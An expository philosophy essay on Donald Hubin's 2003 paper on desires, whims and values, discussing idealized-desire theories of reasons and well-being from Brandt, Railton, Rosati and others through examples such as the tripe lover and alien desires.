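# Donald Hubin's "Desires, Whims and Values" and the dispute over idealized desires

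## Why many philosophers correct desires before counting them

Donald C. Hubin's *Desires, Whims and Values* (*The Journal of Ethics*, 2003) is about where a person's reasons for acting come from. Hubin works in a tradition, loosely descended from David Hume, which holds that reasons come only from what a person wants or values. He spends most of the paper on whether every desire yields a reason. He suggests that a person has reason to satisfy everything she wants for its own sake, unless the desire conflicts with her values.

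Many philosophers think a person's reasons depend on what she would want if she were better informed. They call this idealizing her desires. Hubin reports that the idea is "almost universally accepted" among those who share his starting point, but "Desires, Whims and Values" (2003) spends only about two of its 21 pages on it. The paper gives one example against idealizing and refers the reader to two earlier papers, *Irrational Desires* (1991) and *Hypothetical Motivation* (1996), for the full argument. It is therefore a poor place to learn why anyone idealizes. There are good reasons to do so, and Hubin's objection is hard to assess without knowing them.

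### Desires, reasons and a person's good

Subjectivism is the view that a person's reasons, or her good, rest on her own desires or similar attitudes. A theory of reasons is about what a person has reason to do, while a theory of her good (also called her well-being, or prudential value) is about what benefits her. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, describes prudential value as what we are after when we pursue our own self-interest. What a person has reason to do can differ from what benefits her. For example, if someone wants a forest to outlive her, a subjectivist theory of reasons gives her some reason to leave money for it in her will, but it is far from obvious that the forest's survival benefits her after she dies. Hubin writes about reasons, while Peter Railton, one of the best-known idealizers, writes about a person's good. An objection that succeeds against one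 kind of theory may not apply to the other.

Hubin calls subjectivism about reasons "neo-Humeanism" ("neo" because scholars dispute whether Hume had a theory of reasons for acting at all). It holds that rational advisability is based on an agent's contingent states of wanting or valuing. "Rational advisability" means what a person has reason to do given her ends and the true facts, whatever she believes. In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin gives the example of a friend who wants only to make money on the stock market and asks him for advice. She thinks Megamotors is a good investment, but he knows that the shares are about to crash. Telling her to buy them because she believes in them would be perverse, since she is asking how to reach her goal, not how to do what she thinks will reach it.

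The distinction between derivative and basic desires is also important to this dispute. A derivative desire depends on a more basic desire together with a belief. In Hubin's example, a person wants to put money in a vending machine because she wants a candy bar and believes that the money will get her one. She may want the candy bar, in turn, only because she has a craving and thinks that a candy bar would satisfy it. The chain must end in a basic desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake. Whether a desire is derivative or basic depends on how it relates to the person's other desires now, whatever its history. A derivative desire can therefore become basic, as when Hubin imagines someone who has turned on so many taps for a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps whether or not she gets a drink.

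### What goes wrong if every desire counts

The simplest subjectivist theory counts all of a person's actual desires and nothing else. Hubin agrees with the idealizers that this theory fails. In one example, Gil wants Gwendolyn's attention and learns that she likes muscular men. He sees a comic book advertisement for the Charles Atlas Body Building Course, believes it, and immediately wants to buy the course. The simple theory implies that he has a reason to buy it, even though it will not give him muscles.

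Theories of a person's good have the same problem. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the case of someone who wants a strong drug because he knows nothing of its long-term effects, even though it is bad for him. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, argues that if I would wish I had never sought something had I known it better, my wanting it now is hardly a reason to count it as part of my good. People also fail to want things they would enjoy. A woman who has never thought about skydiving may have no desire to try it, though she would love it.

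None of this yet requires idealizing desires. Hubin's simpler repair is to leave basic desires alone and correct only the beliefs that connect them with actions. Gil wants the course because he wants Gwendolyn's attention, but the course will not get him her attention, so that desire gives him no reason to buy it. The repair also covers the skydiver, because she already wants pleasure and jumping is in fact a way to get it.

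The best cases for the idealizer are those this repair cannot handle, in which the basic desire itself seems to result from a mistake. Suppose a vicious dog bites a small boy, who grows up to dislike all dogs even though he knows that most are harmless. He has no false belief to correct, and his dislike doesn't derive from any further desire. Yet it seems to come from his encounter with one unrepresentative dog, and it is natural to doubt whether it should count as much as a dislike formed through long acquaintance with many dogs.

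Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, thought such things happen because people come to want a kind of event partly by meeting it together with pleasant experiences, and this learning can go wrong. In an abstract for *Preferences* (1998), a collection edited by Fehige and Wessels, he lists the ways. A preference may come from a poor representation of the facts, a passing mood or need, generalizing from abnormal cases, overlooking something unpleasant about the object, failing to tell different things apart, what teachers suggested, or false or unjustified beliefs. Most of these can affect a basic desire as easily as a derivative one. If Brandt is right, a theory that corrects only beliefs about means will leave many errors uncorrected.

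### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt's remedy, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), was a test that he called cognitive psychotherapy. The name misleads a little, since he meant no actual school of therapy. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, reconstructs it in detail, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Take a desire for something for its own sake, one that would persist if the person put all thought of the likely consequences out of her mind.
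2. Assemble the available information that bears on it. For the desire to have children, Hubin suggests dirty diapers, sleepless nights and endless squabbles, while granting that there is something to say on the other side.
3. Have the person represent this information to herself repeatedly, as vividly as possible, and at an appropriate time.
4. Keep out every other influence: the prestige of the therapist, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation.
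5. See which desires remain. A desire that would not survive is irrational. A desire that would survive, or that the process would produce, is rational.

The test concerns what would happen if a person went through these steps, so nobody actually has to. The third step is for people like the man who dislikes dogs, who already has the relevant belief but whose feelings it has never affected. Brandt included the fourth because he wanted to explain "good" as "rationally desired" without using value words in the explanation. If the therapist's approval influenced the result, values would get back in. He therefore called the procedure "value-free reflection", a phrase Adrian Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*.

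Brandt then graded actions by the same standard. As Hubin summarizes him, an action is rational "to a first approximation" if the agent would have done it with her present desires and the best possible beliefs. It is fully rational if, in addition, all her desires would pass the test, so this second grade idealizes her desires as well as her beliefs. Hubin does not object to the first grade, which is close to what he means by rational advisability.

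Some desires take hold so early and so firmly that no amount of information would change them, and under Brandt's test these are rational. Brandt noticed this awkward result and accepted it. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and his job, fully aware of what is happening, then has a rational desire to drink. Piper complains that Brandt has separated psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones. Both objections arise because the test depends on how information would affect a particular mind, not on whether that effect is the right response to the information. Brandt could hardly have added a standard of right response, because such a standard looks like a value, and he was trying to explain values. To deal with unwelcome desires, Hubin turns instead to what the person herself values.

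### Railton's informed advisor

Railton's test has two stages. In the first, he imagines an actual person, A, turned into A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of A's body, psychology, circumstances and history, and of the laws of nature that govern them. A+ also makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. In the second stage, Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. Later writers call A+ an ideal advisor.

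Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk, which is familiar and which he hopes will settle his stomach. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of Lonnie. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated as well as homesick, though people often can't tell from how they feel that they are dehydrated. He also knows that milk is hard to digest and would make both the stomach and the dehydration worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon make Lonnie feel better and even ease his homesickness. Although he knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids, he would want himself, in Lonnie's place, to want them, or at least to act as if he did. So clear fluids, not milk, are good for Lonnie. Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same state but happens to want clear fluids and drinks them.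 Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless, because Tad's wants fitted his interests better.

On Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks on offer, not because his advisor endorses them. The advisor, Lonnie-Plus, wants them for Lonnie because he knows those facts. His informed desire is like a reading on a reliable instrument. This comparison will matter later, because an instrument may disturb what it measures.

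The Lonnie case is weaker evidence for idealizing than it looks. Lonnie wants to feel better, and insofar as he wants the milk for that purpose, his desire for it is derivative and rests on a false belief. Hubin can therefore agree with Railton about the milk and the clear fluids without appealing to Lonnie-Plus. They disagree only about whatever craving remains once the false belief is gone, which is simply a wish for something that tastes of home.

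Railton asks what A+, the fully informed version of A, would want for A rather than for himself, because full information changes a person's situation as well as his judgement. In Railton's example, A+ has no use for more knowledge because he already has all there is, whereas A might do well to want more. Shemmer gives a plainer example, in which an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and found joy in proving hard theorems. The informed self's desire to prove another theorem is very little evidence of what would make the labourer's life go well. This is why Railton's formula uses "want" twice: a person's good consists in "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue".

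Railton defines a person's good by what an informed version of him, A+, would want him to want, so the answer depends on how A+ feels about him. Shemmer points out that an informed self might want leisure for himself and hard work for his ignorant counterpart, and nobody would conclude that hard work is good for the counterpart. The theory needs the informed self to be benevolent, but being benevolent means aiming at someone's good, which is what Railton set out to define. Railton also concedes, in a footnote, that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own present desires aside, and that giving someone the information may "perturb his psychology". He regards this as a measurement problem that calls for caution, not as a ground for scepticism about people's interests. Hubin's case against idealizing starts from much the same phenomenon and draws a harsher conclusion.

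### Two intuitions

In *Facts and values* (1986, reprinted 2003), Railton argues that a theory of a person's good should still refer to her desires, despite all these errors. A theory could instead list things that are good for people whatever they want, such as health and knowledge. But Railton thinks that something can be good for a person only if she would find it at least somewhat attractive when she was rational and knew all about it. Otherwise, the supposed good would be alien to her. Lonnie does not want clear fluids now, but he could come to want them by learning things about himself.

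Don Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), traced the appeal of such theories to two intuitions: that a person's good is tied to her motivation, and that informed motivation is superior to uninformed motivation. The simple theory accounts for the first intuition but not the second, as the cases of Gil and the drug-taker show. A bare list of goods doesn't account for the first. Idealizing desires seems to account for both, which largely explains why so many people who disagree about much else have adopted it.

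Correcting desires loosens the tie between a person's good and her motivation, because she may never acquire the motivation she would have if she were fully informed. Railton thinks that her good would still have enough connection to her actual motivation. Suppose she wants something and wonders whether it is really good for her. If she became vividly convinced that, fully informed, she would not want herself to want it, she would presumably feel that this counted against acting on the desire, even if the desire stayed. As Railton says, this is a claim about human psychology, and reason or logic need not require her to respond this way. The claim seems true of most people most of the time, but it does not explain why information should have this authority. Idealizers differ on that, and David Sobel's answer is that an informed desire is directed at the option as it really is.

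### Filtering and generating

Idealizing can mean two things, and the arguments for them are not equally strong. A filtering account counts only the desires a person actually has and would still have under ideal conditions, so information can remove a desire but not add one. A generating account counts every desire she would have under those conditions, including ones she has never had. Hubin notes that most idealizers generate as well as filter. For example, Brandt counts a desire as rational if his process would produce it, and Railton's advisor can recommend clear fluids to a man who has no wish for them.

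Filtering is the more cautious policy. It counts only desires the person really has, so it ties reasons to her motivation as closely as the simple theory does. But it cannot add reasons for people whose problem is that they want too little. A man who grew up without music, for example, would come to love it for its own sake if he knew it. On a filtering account, he has a reason to listen only if a desire he already has, perhaps for pleasure, would lead him to music. On a generating account, he can have a reason without such a desire, which is much of the appeal of these accounts.

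Both filtering and generating accounts may discard a desire that should have counted, which Hubin calls a truant. Only a generating account can also add a desire that should not count, called a counterfeit.

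## Hubin's objection that better information can distort desires

Like Brandt and Railton, Hubin does not want people to act on their mistakes, but he thinks most mistakes need a smaller correction than idealizing desires. Correcting Gil's beliefs is enough to remove his reason to buy the Charles Atlas course. An idealizer would also conclude that Gil has no reason to buy it, but on the grounds that a well-informed Gil would stop wanting it.

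Cases like Gil's can't show which route is better, but the routes explain the verdict differently. In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin gives the example of a friend who wants to buy shares in Megamotors just before they crash. Her desire would disappear if she knew the facts, and it would be irrational for her to buy. Hubin says it would be irrational because she wants to make money and these shares will lose it, not because her desire would disappear.

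Hubin argues that the woman in the skydiving case had a reason to skydive all along, because she already desired pleasure. The case looks harder because information would give her a new desire, which might seem to be the source of her reason. To support his answer, Hubin imagines a person who wants something that a certain action would bring about with no downside for her. She has no aversion to the action, but because of a quirk in her brain, no amount of vivid information would make her want to do it. She still seems to have a reason to do it, so the reason can't depend on a desire that information would produce.

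That argument works against Brandt, whose test depends on how information would affect a particular mind. Whether it works against Railton is less clear, because his informed advisor makes no mistakes about means and so, by definition, has no such quirk.

People also misdescribe what they want. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which Hubin discusses in the 2003 paper, Mr White uses a magic charm to wish his dead son alive again. A mangled, half-decayed body apparently comes to the door. Hubin says Mr White got what he wished for but not what he wanted, because his words left out most of what he wanted. Reasons rest on the desire itself, not on what a person says or even believes about it, so the desire needs no correcting. This is plausible, but the natural way to find out what Mr White really wanted is to ask how he would react to various outcomes, which is close to the idealizer's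 question. Hubin can reply that these reactions are only evidence of a desire Mr White already had.

### The woman who loves tripe

That leaves basic desires, where Hubin thinks idealizing does harm. He imagines a woman who loves the taste of tripe, which is the stomach lining of an animal. If she became vividly aware of where it comes from, she would lose her desire to eat it and gain a desire never to eat it again, however good it tasted. Her reaction would come from squeamishness, not from any principle against eating stomachs. She may even know the source already and be put off only by picturing it vividly.

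Hubin thinks that this woman has a reason to eat the tripe, because she wants to, and no reason to avoid it, provided that avoiding it would satisfy none of her current desires. Her desire for tripe would not survive idealization, so it stops counting although it should count (the truant). She would also acquire an aversion to tripe, which starts counting although it should not (the counterfeit). On a filtering account, she only loses her reason to eat the tripe, while on a generating account she also gains a reason to avoid it.

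Idealizers can't easily avoid the problem by dropping the demand for vividness. Brandt needs vividness to change the feelings of people like the man who dislikes dogs, but it also turns the woman against tripe.

The tripe example has a weakness similar to the one in Railton's story of Lonnie and the milk. The woman may want tripe only because she wants to taste something delicious. Her desire for tripe would then be derivative, and she would presumably still have the underlying desire after touring the slaughterhouse. An idealizer who tests only basic desires could say that she has a reason to eat the tripe after all, since she does find it delicious. This reply recovers the missing reason, the truant, but the new aversion would still be a counterfeit.

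Another of Hubin's 1991 examples avoids this difficulty. Suppose you want to spend your life with someone, but you would lose that desire if you knew every thought the person has ever had. You will never know all those thoughts. Hubin asks why the effect of knowing them should give you a reason to leave. The desire to share a life with a particular person is plausibly a basic desire, so the idealizer can't rescue it by pointing to another desire behind it.

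It matters what the thoughts are. If your partner secretly despises you, you may well have a reason to leave. But Hubin can explain that without idealizing your desires, because you presumably want your partner to love you, and staying won't get you that. He has in mind a person who would lose their desire out of insecurity on learning of the ordinary petty and disloyal thoughts that most people have about those they love.

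Hubin argued the point at greatest length in *Hypothetical Motivation* (1996), which takes its title from his name for idealizing theories of reasons. He reports that Richard Arneson calls this objection "the decisive objection" to such theories. Arneson's article, *Human Flourishing versus Desire Satisfaction* (1999), is about well-being rather than reasons, but the tripe case applies easily to both. The dinner seems good for the woman even if a slaughterhouse tour would spoil her appetite for it.

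### Whether a desire would survive and whether it should

In Hubin's most extreme case, vivid awareness of all the relevant facts might put a person's brain into an electrochemical state that gave her bizarre, unrelated desires or left her unable to desire anything, even if she was neither squeamish nor insecure. We would learn nothing from this about whether her original desire was rational. Brandt could rule such cases out, but Hubin thinks the qualifications would seem ad hoc.

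Hubin concludes that what matters is whether a desire *should* survive the process, but Brandt's procedure shows only whether it *would*. Judging whether it should requires a standard for responding well to information, which Brandt deliberately left out.

Hubin offers a standard for derivative desires, but he doesn't think anyone has found one for basic desires. The investor's desire for Megamotors shares, which is derivative, should not survive because the shares would not get her the money she wants them for. Later in *Irrational Desires*, he discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a minor pain next Wednesday. Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational because it draws an arbitrary line. Hubin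 replies that a line is arbitrary only relative to some standard, and that Parfit would have to show that reason requires his standard. He says it is easy to construct a standard that condemns any given set of desires, or one that endorses any given consistent set.

So the word "should" matters less in Hubin's theory than one might expect. In practice, his 1991 theory removes derivative desires that depend on false beliefs and keeps every basic desire. The man who dislikes dogs shows why this is a problem. His case is much like the tripe case, since vivid awareness of the facts would remove each person's attitude. Many people will want to keep the woman's love of tripe and discount the man's dislike of dogs, but Brandt's test discards both attitudes and Hubin's theory keeps both.

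The two cases do seem to differ. The man's dislike rests on treating one vicious dog as typical, and meeting other dogs would correct that. The woman's pleasure in tripe involves no comparable mistake about tripe. An idealizer who relied on this difference would have a better test than Brandt's, but it would require the kind of standard Brandt wanted to avoid. Hubin would have to explain why a desire that rests on a bad sample should count in full.

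### What Railton could reply

Railton published his account in 1986, before any of Hubin's papers on the subject, and neither he nor Connie Rosati, another theorist of personal good, seems to have answered Hubin directly. The replies below are reconstructions from their theories. Both write about a person's good, so applying their theories to the tripe case means asking whether the dinner is good for the woman.

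Hubin aimed the 1991 version of his objection at Brandt, and Railton's test handles the tripe case better. Brandt's test depends on what the woman would want after the vivid lesson, whereas Railton's depends on what her informed self would want her to want if that informed self were to find herself in the woman's actual condition. The informed self knows that in this condition the woman loves the taste and doesn't dwell on stomachs. The informed self may be too disgusted to look at the dish and still want the woman to enjoy it, much as someone who can't stand oysters may order them for a friend. If she does, Railton's test neither misses a desire that reflects the woman's values nor counts one that doesn't.

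This answers the simplest form of the objection, in which the informed person's own appetite determines what is good for the actual person. But the answer works only if the informed woman's disgust is limited to what she herself would eat, and disgust often extends further. Many squeamish people would object today to eating tripe tomorrow, even if they were guaranteed never to find out what it was. If the woman's informed self is like that, she will want the actual woman not to want tripe, and the information will have distorted her advice as well as her appetite. Whether tripe is good for the woman would then depend on how far her disgust would extend, which has little to do with how much she would enjoy her dinner.

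The partner case is similar. An informed self who has read all of her partner's thoughts might say that her uninformed counterpart should stay, since she will never know them. Or the informed self might be too hurt to want anyone to stay, especially herself.

Railton could treat both as measurement problems, as he does when he concedes that information may disturb the advisor's psychology. On this view, the dinner is good for the woman because of facts about her tastes and the food, and a disgusted advisor is a faulty instrument for detecting those facts. But a thermometer can be wrong only because the temperature is independent of its reading, and Railton identifies the facts that make something good for a person by what her advisor would want. To call the advisor's response a misreading, he needs another way to tell which response would have been correct, which reintroduces Hubin's "should."

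Railton could instead build the corrections into the advisor. Ruling out an advisor whose brain has stopped producing desires seems no more ad hoc than ruling out a drunk one. Squeamishness is harder to rule out, because it may be a settled part of the woman's character. An advisor without it would give better advice about tripe, but she would also be less like the woman she is advising. The more such traits Railton removes, the less obvious it is why the woman should listen to the advisor.

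### Rosati against the ideal advisor

Rosati raised a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full-Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), a critique of ideal-advisor theories. Norlin (1995) sets out the paper's two main arguments in a review.

One problem concerns the advisor's authority. Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and she may not care what her advisor wants. Suppose she freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how uncomfortable this makes them, her advisor must be able to empathize with them. But if she has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic advisor wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

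Rosati also doubts that the idea of an ideal advisor makes sense. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because neither changes your tastes. But someone deciding whether to become attentive and sympathetic or to stay stubbornly blind to other people's feelings is choosing which sensibilities to have. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer one.

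Norlin thinks the second argument raises vexing problems but doesn't prove that an ideal advisor is impossible, which seems fair. He regards the first as partly empirical, since it depends on whether real people would care what their advisors wanted. Beaulieu's response to Rosati may also offer a reply to it. Rosati holds that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu treats those ideals as part of her motivational system. The advisor would then presumably start with the person's ideals as well as her appetites, and might be less of a stranger to her.

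Rosati's arguments and Hubin's overlap less than they seem to. In Hubin's cases, information changes desires in a way that has nothing to do with understanding, whereas Rosati argues that the advisor's perfect understanding makes her a stranger to the person she advises. The two objections therefore call for different repairs. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information, and suggests that she might accept an account limited to what the person is capable of knowing. This limit would also answer Hubin's partner case, since nobody can know another person's every thought. But it would not answer his tripe case, since anyone can easily learn where tripe comes from.

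### Two-tier internalism

Although Rosati criticizes ideal advisors, she did not give up on idealized conditions. In 1996 she defended what she calls two-tier internalism, "internalism" being the view that nothing can be good for a person without some link to her own psychology. As Hawkins explains it, something can be good for a person only if it meets two requirements:

1. Under ideal conditions for judging her good, and thinking of her actual situation as one she is about to enter, she would want it for her actual self.
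2. Under ordinary good conditions, she cares about what she would want under those ideal conditions. Ordinary good conditions exclude such things as being asleep, drunk, delusional or clinically depressed.

These are necessary conditions. They limit what can be good for a person but don't explain what makes it good, so Rosati can accept them without holding that a person's good consists in getting what she wants, or would want. Rosati has since written that there are "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject any desire theory of welfare.

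The second requirement partly meets Hubin's worry. If the tripe lover, sober and in an ordinary frame of mind, learns that a vivid enough film would put her off tripe for life, but knows that this would be mere squeamishness, she probably won't care. Vivid exposure to the facts then has no authority for her about what to eat, and Rosati would have to look for ideal conditions whose results she does care about. This provides a version of the missing standard, based on the woman's own concerns rather than an outside theory of what people ought to want.

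It doesn't guarantee the right result, however. Someone who prides herself on facing facts may defer to her informed self on principle, without foreseeing that the facts would affect her through squeamishness. She would meet both requirements, and they could still fail to rule out an aversion to tripe.

Brandt argued that people have reason to want rational desires, partly because most people prefer to have them. Hubin agrees that most of us have such a reason, but only because of something we already want or value, and he quotes Brandt's own admission that the argument fails for anyone "uninterested in happiness or avoiding dissonance". By the same logic, if the woman wants to follow her informed self's wishes, that actual desire gives her some reason to skip the tripe. Hubin and Rosati therefore agree more than their terms suggest, since both make the authority of informed desires depend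 on whether the actual person cares about them. But Rosati still holds that something is good for a person only if that person would approve of it under ideal conditions, while Hubin thinks a basic desire can give a reason without such approval.

Hawkins doubts that the ideal conditions are needed for goods a person already has. Her example is Samia, a newspaper writer who gets neither pleasure nor happiness from writing and sees no value in it. Hawkins can't imagine anything, including facts about what Samia would want under ideal conditions, that would persuade her that writing is good in itself for Samia now. She proposes a more direct test. Something a person is aware of can be good in itself for her only if she responds to it positively or has a continuing positive attitude to it. If she is unaware of it, it must be something she would respond to positively if she were aware of it. The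 tripe lover meets this test by enjoying her dinner, regardless of how she would react to a film about butchery.

Hawkins drops the demand for motivation for goods that a person could have but doesn't yet. She imagines Martha, an artist with recurrent depression who correctly suspects that her illness improves her art. A drug would end the depressions and make healthy relationships possible, but it would slightly change her personality and make her much less creative. Suppose life with the drug would be the best one open to her. Martha could know all the facts about that life and still feel no motivation to pursue it, because she doesn't identify with the person she would become. Hawkins thinks she would still have most reason to take the drug. Hubin can agree only if the drug would best serve what Martha now wants for its own sake, and she may want to go on making good art more than she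 wants the misery to stop.

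## Alien desires, innocent whims and the role of values

Hubin's case against idealizing supports the standard neo-Humean theory, according to which every basic desire gives a person some reason to satisfy it. But in the 2003 paper he argues that this theory counts too many desires as giving reasons. Some desires seem to deserve no weight at all, and better information would not always remove them.

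### Desires that cost too much

In "The Monkey's Paw", Mr White wishes for £200 to pay off his house. The money comes to him through an accident that kills his son, whom he later wishes alive again. White didn't know this would happen, but rational advisability depends on the true facts. Hubin also supposes that White wanted to own his home outright for its own sake, so he doesn't rely on the easy reply that White wanted the money only as a means. The standard theory then implies that White had some reason to make a wish that would kill his son, which critics find absurd.

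Hubin accepts the implication that White had a reason to make the wish, but says that his other reasons "swamped" it. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special about Humeanism*, defends this reply at more length with a case borrowed from Larry Temkin, in which the Devil offers a parched hiker a cold ale in return for her child's soul. Saying that she has a reason to accept would be bizarre, because it suggests that the reason is worth considering, but the claim may still be true. Similarly, a man whose house has burned down will save on heating, but nobody should tell him so. The critic has to show that the claim about the hiker is false, not just odd to say.

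Critics may reply that they can see she has no such reason. Hubin compares them to passengers in a speeding boat who think they can feel whether a feeble second propeller is pushing the other way. This is a fair reply to the critics, but it doesn't show that she has even a weak reason. To show that, Hubin relies on cases where nothing competes with the desire. Walking home from a formal occasion in the rain, he has a whim to take off his shoes, roll up his trousers and stomp through the puddles. If this wouldn't interfere with anything else he wants, he seems to have a reason to do it.

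Heathwood notes that even Thomas Scanlon, who generally holds that reasons come from the value of what a person wants rather than from her wanting it, is open to desires giving reasons in "special, rather trivial cases".

White's second wish went wrong in a different way, because he did not want the mangled body at the door at all. Hubin gives a parallel case in which he longs for his estranged brother's respect, and a psychosurgeon offers to produce it by operating on the brother's brain. Hubin might deny having any reason to accept, even a swamped one, since he never wanted respect obtained in that way.

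The suicidal whim is harder to classify. People who seem to have no reason to kill themselves sometimes report a fascination with stepping off a cliff. Hubin thinks that if this is a desire, the reason it gives is far outweighed by other reasons. But he suspects that it is sometimes not a desire at all. Just as a person can entertain a thought without believing it, she may toy with the idea of wanting to jump without wanting to.

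### Why alien desires are harder

Hubin thinks alien desires are a real problem for the standard theory. These are desires that a person feels but does not identify with, and that conflict with her values, by which he means the concerns she uses to define who she is and what her life is about. His examples include an unwilling addict's craving for her drug and a loving mother's sudden urge to kill her baby. He sees this difference reflected in ordinary speech, where "I want a drink" is a natural way to ask for help getting one, while "I have a desire for a drink" is closer to what someone would tell a psychiatrist.

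A desire's origin doesn't matter on this definition. Noggle (1995), in *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, uses "alien desire" differently, for motivation like Jack's. A kidnapper has conditioned Jack to feel an urge to bark whenever he sees a necktie. For Hubin, this urge is alien only if it conflicts with Jack's values. If Jack doesn't mind barking, and barking has little downside for him, he has a reason to bark.

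Hubin could say that alien desires give swamped reasons too, and he thinks one might be able to "make a go" of this. But alien desires can be strong and persistent. If a stronger desire gives a stronger reason, the addict's craving might outweigh everything else, and the theory would then imply that she should take the drug. To avoid this, the standard theory would need to limit the strength of reasons that come from alien desires. The mother's urge doesn't raise this problem, since her love for the child easily outweighs it. Her case counts against the standard theory only for those who think the urge should have no weight at all. Hubin finds this view more faithful to the experience than saying that she has a small reason to kill her baby, but he admits that it is "not obviously true".

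### Two ways to use a person's values

To exclude alien desires, a neo-Humean has to count only some of a person's attitudes. Hubin considers two theories that do this:

- **Value-Based Neo-Humeanism:** a person has a reason to do something if, only if, and because doing it would promote her intrinsic values.
- **Value-Screened Neo-Humeanism:** a person has a reason to do something if, only if, and because doing it would help satisfy a desire, value or other positive attitude of hers that does not conflict with her values.

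The table applies both theories and the standard one to four of Hubin's cases. The golfer is his brother-in-law, who plans to play in every county in Illinois and every American state. Suppose that neither the golf nor the puddle-splashing expresses a value or conflicts with one.

| Desire | Standard theory | Value-based theory | Value-screened theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splashing in puddles | A reason | No reason | A reason |
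| Golf in every Illinois county | A reason | No reason | A reason |
| The unwilling addict's craving | A reason, perhaps a strong one | No reason | No reason |
| The mother's urge | A reason, heavily outweighed | No reason | No reason |

Hubin chooses the value-screened theory because only it gives the answers he wants in all four cases. The value-based theory gives those answers for the addict and the mother, but it also excludes innocent whims and many ordinary appetites and projects as sources of reasons. For example, someone who smells freshly baked brownies wants one, though eating brownies is hardly among her values.

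A defender of the value-based theory could say that the puddle-splasher values spontaneity, or *joie de vivre*, and that splashing promotes it. Hubin replies that this is "one thought too many", because wanting to splash seems to be reason enough without a more serious attitude behind it. He adds that this defense resembles the anti-Humean view that desires never give reasons by themselves, and that some further principle is needed to justify satisfying them.

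On the value-based theory, whims never give reasons because they are the wrong kind of attitude. On the value-screened theory, the same desire can give a reason to one person but not another, depending on their values. An addict whose values don't conflict with her drug use has a reason to take the drug, but an unwilling addict has none. The unwilling addict's values prevent her craving, however strong, from giving her a reason, rather than outweighing a reason it gives.

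### A change of mind

In 1991, Hubin denied that a satisfiable basic desire could be rationally impotent, that is, could give no reason at all, not even an outweighed one. In 2003 he changed his mind, using alien desires as his example.

Hubin's main view in 1991 counted the whim to splash in puddles as giving a reason, but a note to the 1991 paper allowed that fleeting desires without support from a person's values might give none. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, went further and favoured basing reasons on what a person intrinsically values. In 2003 he rejected this value-based theory because it excludes innocent whims, which he again counted as giving reasons.

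The new theory still doesn't idealize anyone's desires, because it screens them by the values the person actually has. The woman who loves tripe keeps her reason to eat it, since her squeamishness is not one of her values. A committed vegetarian with a craving for tripe would have no such reason, regardless of how a tour of a slaughterhouse would affect her. Hubin doesn't call the vegetarian's craving irrational in itself, since it would give someone with different values a reason to eat tripe.

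Other neo-Humeans both screen desires and idealize them. In *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, Shemmer (2013) follows Michael Bratman in holding that a person endorses a desire by adopting a policy of treating it as a source of reasons, provided that this policy fits with her other such policies. Shemmer adds that the desire must be intrinsic and fully informed. His test is stricter than Hubin's because the person must endorse a whim for it to provide reasons, whereas Hubin lets a whim provide reasons unless something conflicts with it.

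### What counts as a value, and as a conflict

Hubin admits that he has no worked-out account of values, saying only that they tend to last, remain fairly stable when a person reflects on them, and explain many of her other desires. A long addiction can also fit this description. The craving may last for years, survive any amount of reflection, and explain why the addict wants money and the company of dealers. Hubin therefore needs another feature to distinguish the craving from the addict's values. He rejects the familiar proposal that values are simply desires about which of one's desires to act on. He could require values to survive *informed* reflection, but that would bring idealization back.

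Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, offers a more promising test. He treats a value as a core motive that a person cannot imagine losing without imagining a change in who she is. The unwilling addict can easily imagine losing her craving without such a change, and she would be delighted to lose it. Noggle is writing about well-being, and he uses the test to limit idealization rather than to replace it. His account corrects a person's peripheral desires and leaves her core values alone.

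Noggle concedes that there is no sharp line between core and periphery. This is a bigger problem for Hubin than for Noggle, because on Hubin's theory a small difference in how central a concern is could decide whether a strong desire that conflicts with it counts in full or not at all.

Hubin also needs to explain when a desire conflicts with a value. If it does so whenever satisfying it takes time or money that could have served the value, the golfer's trips might conflict with his devotion to his children, and so would most of what anyone does for fun. The value-screened theory would then exclude nearly as much as the value-based one. If a desire conflicts with a value only when nobody could possibly satisfy both, the theory would still exclude the mother's urge to kill the child she loves, but it might allow the addict's craving, since taking the drug once need not ruin anything she cares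 about.

Even with a good definition of conflict, Hubin would still need the swamped-reasons reply. Suppose the mother also wants some quiet. That desire conflicts with none of her values, and killing the baby would satisfy it, so the theory seems to imply that she has a reason to kill the baby after all. Hubin could say that this reason is swamped, as he does about the £200, or that she doesn't want quiet obtained in that way, as he does about his brother's respect. Both replies are reasonable, but if a swamped reason is tolerable here, it is harder to see why a swamped reason arising from her urge was intolerable.

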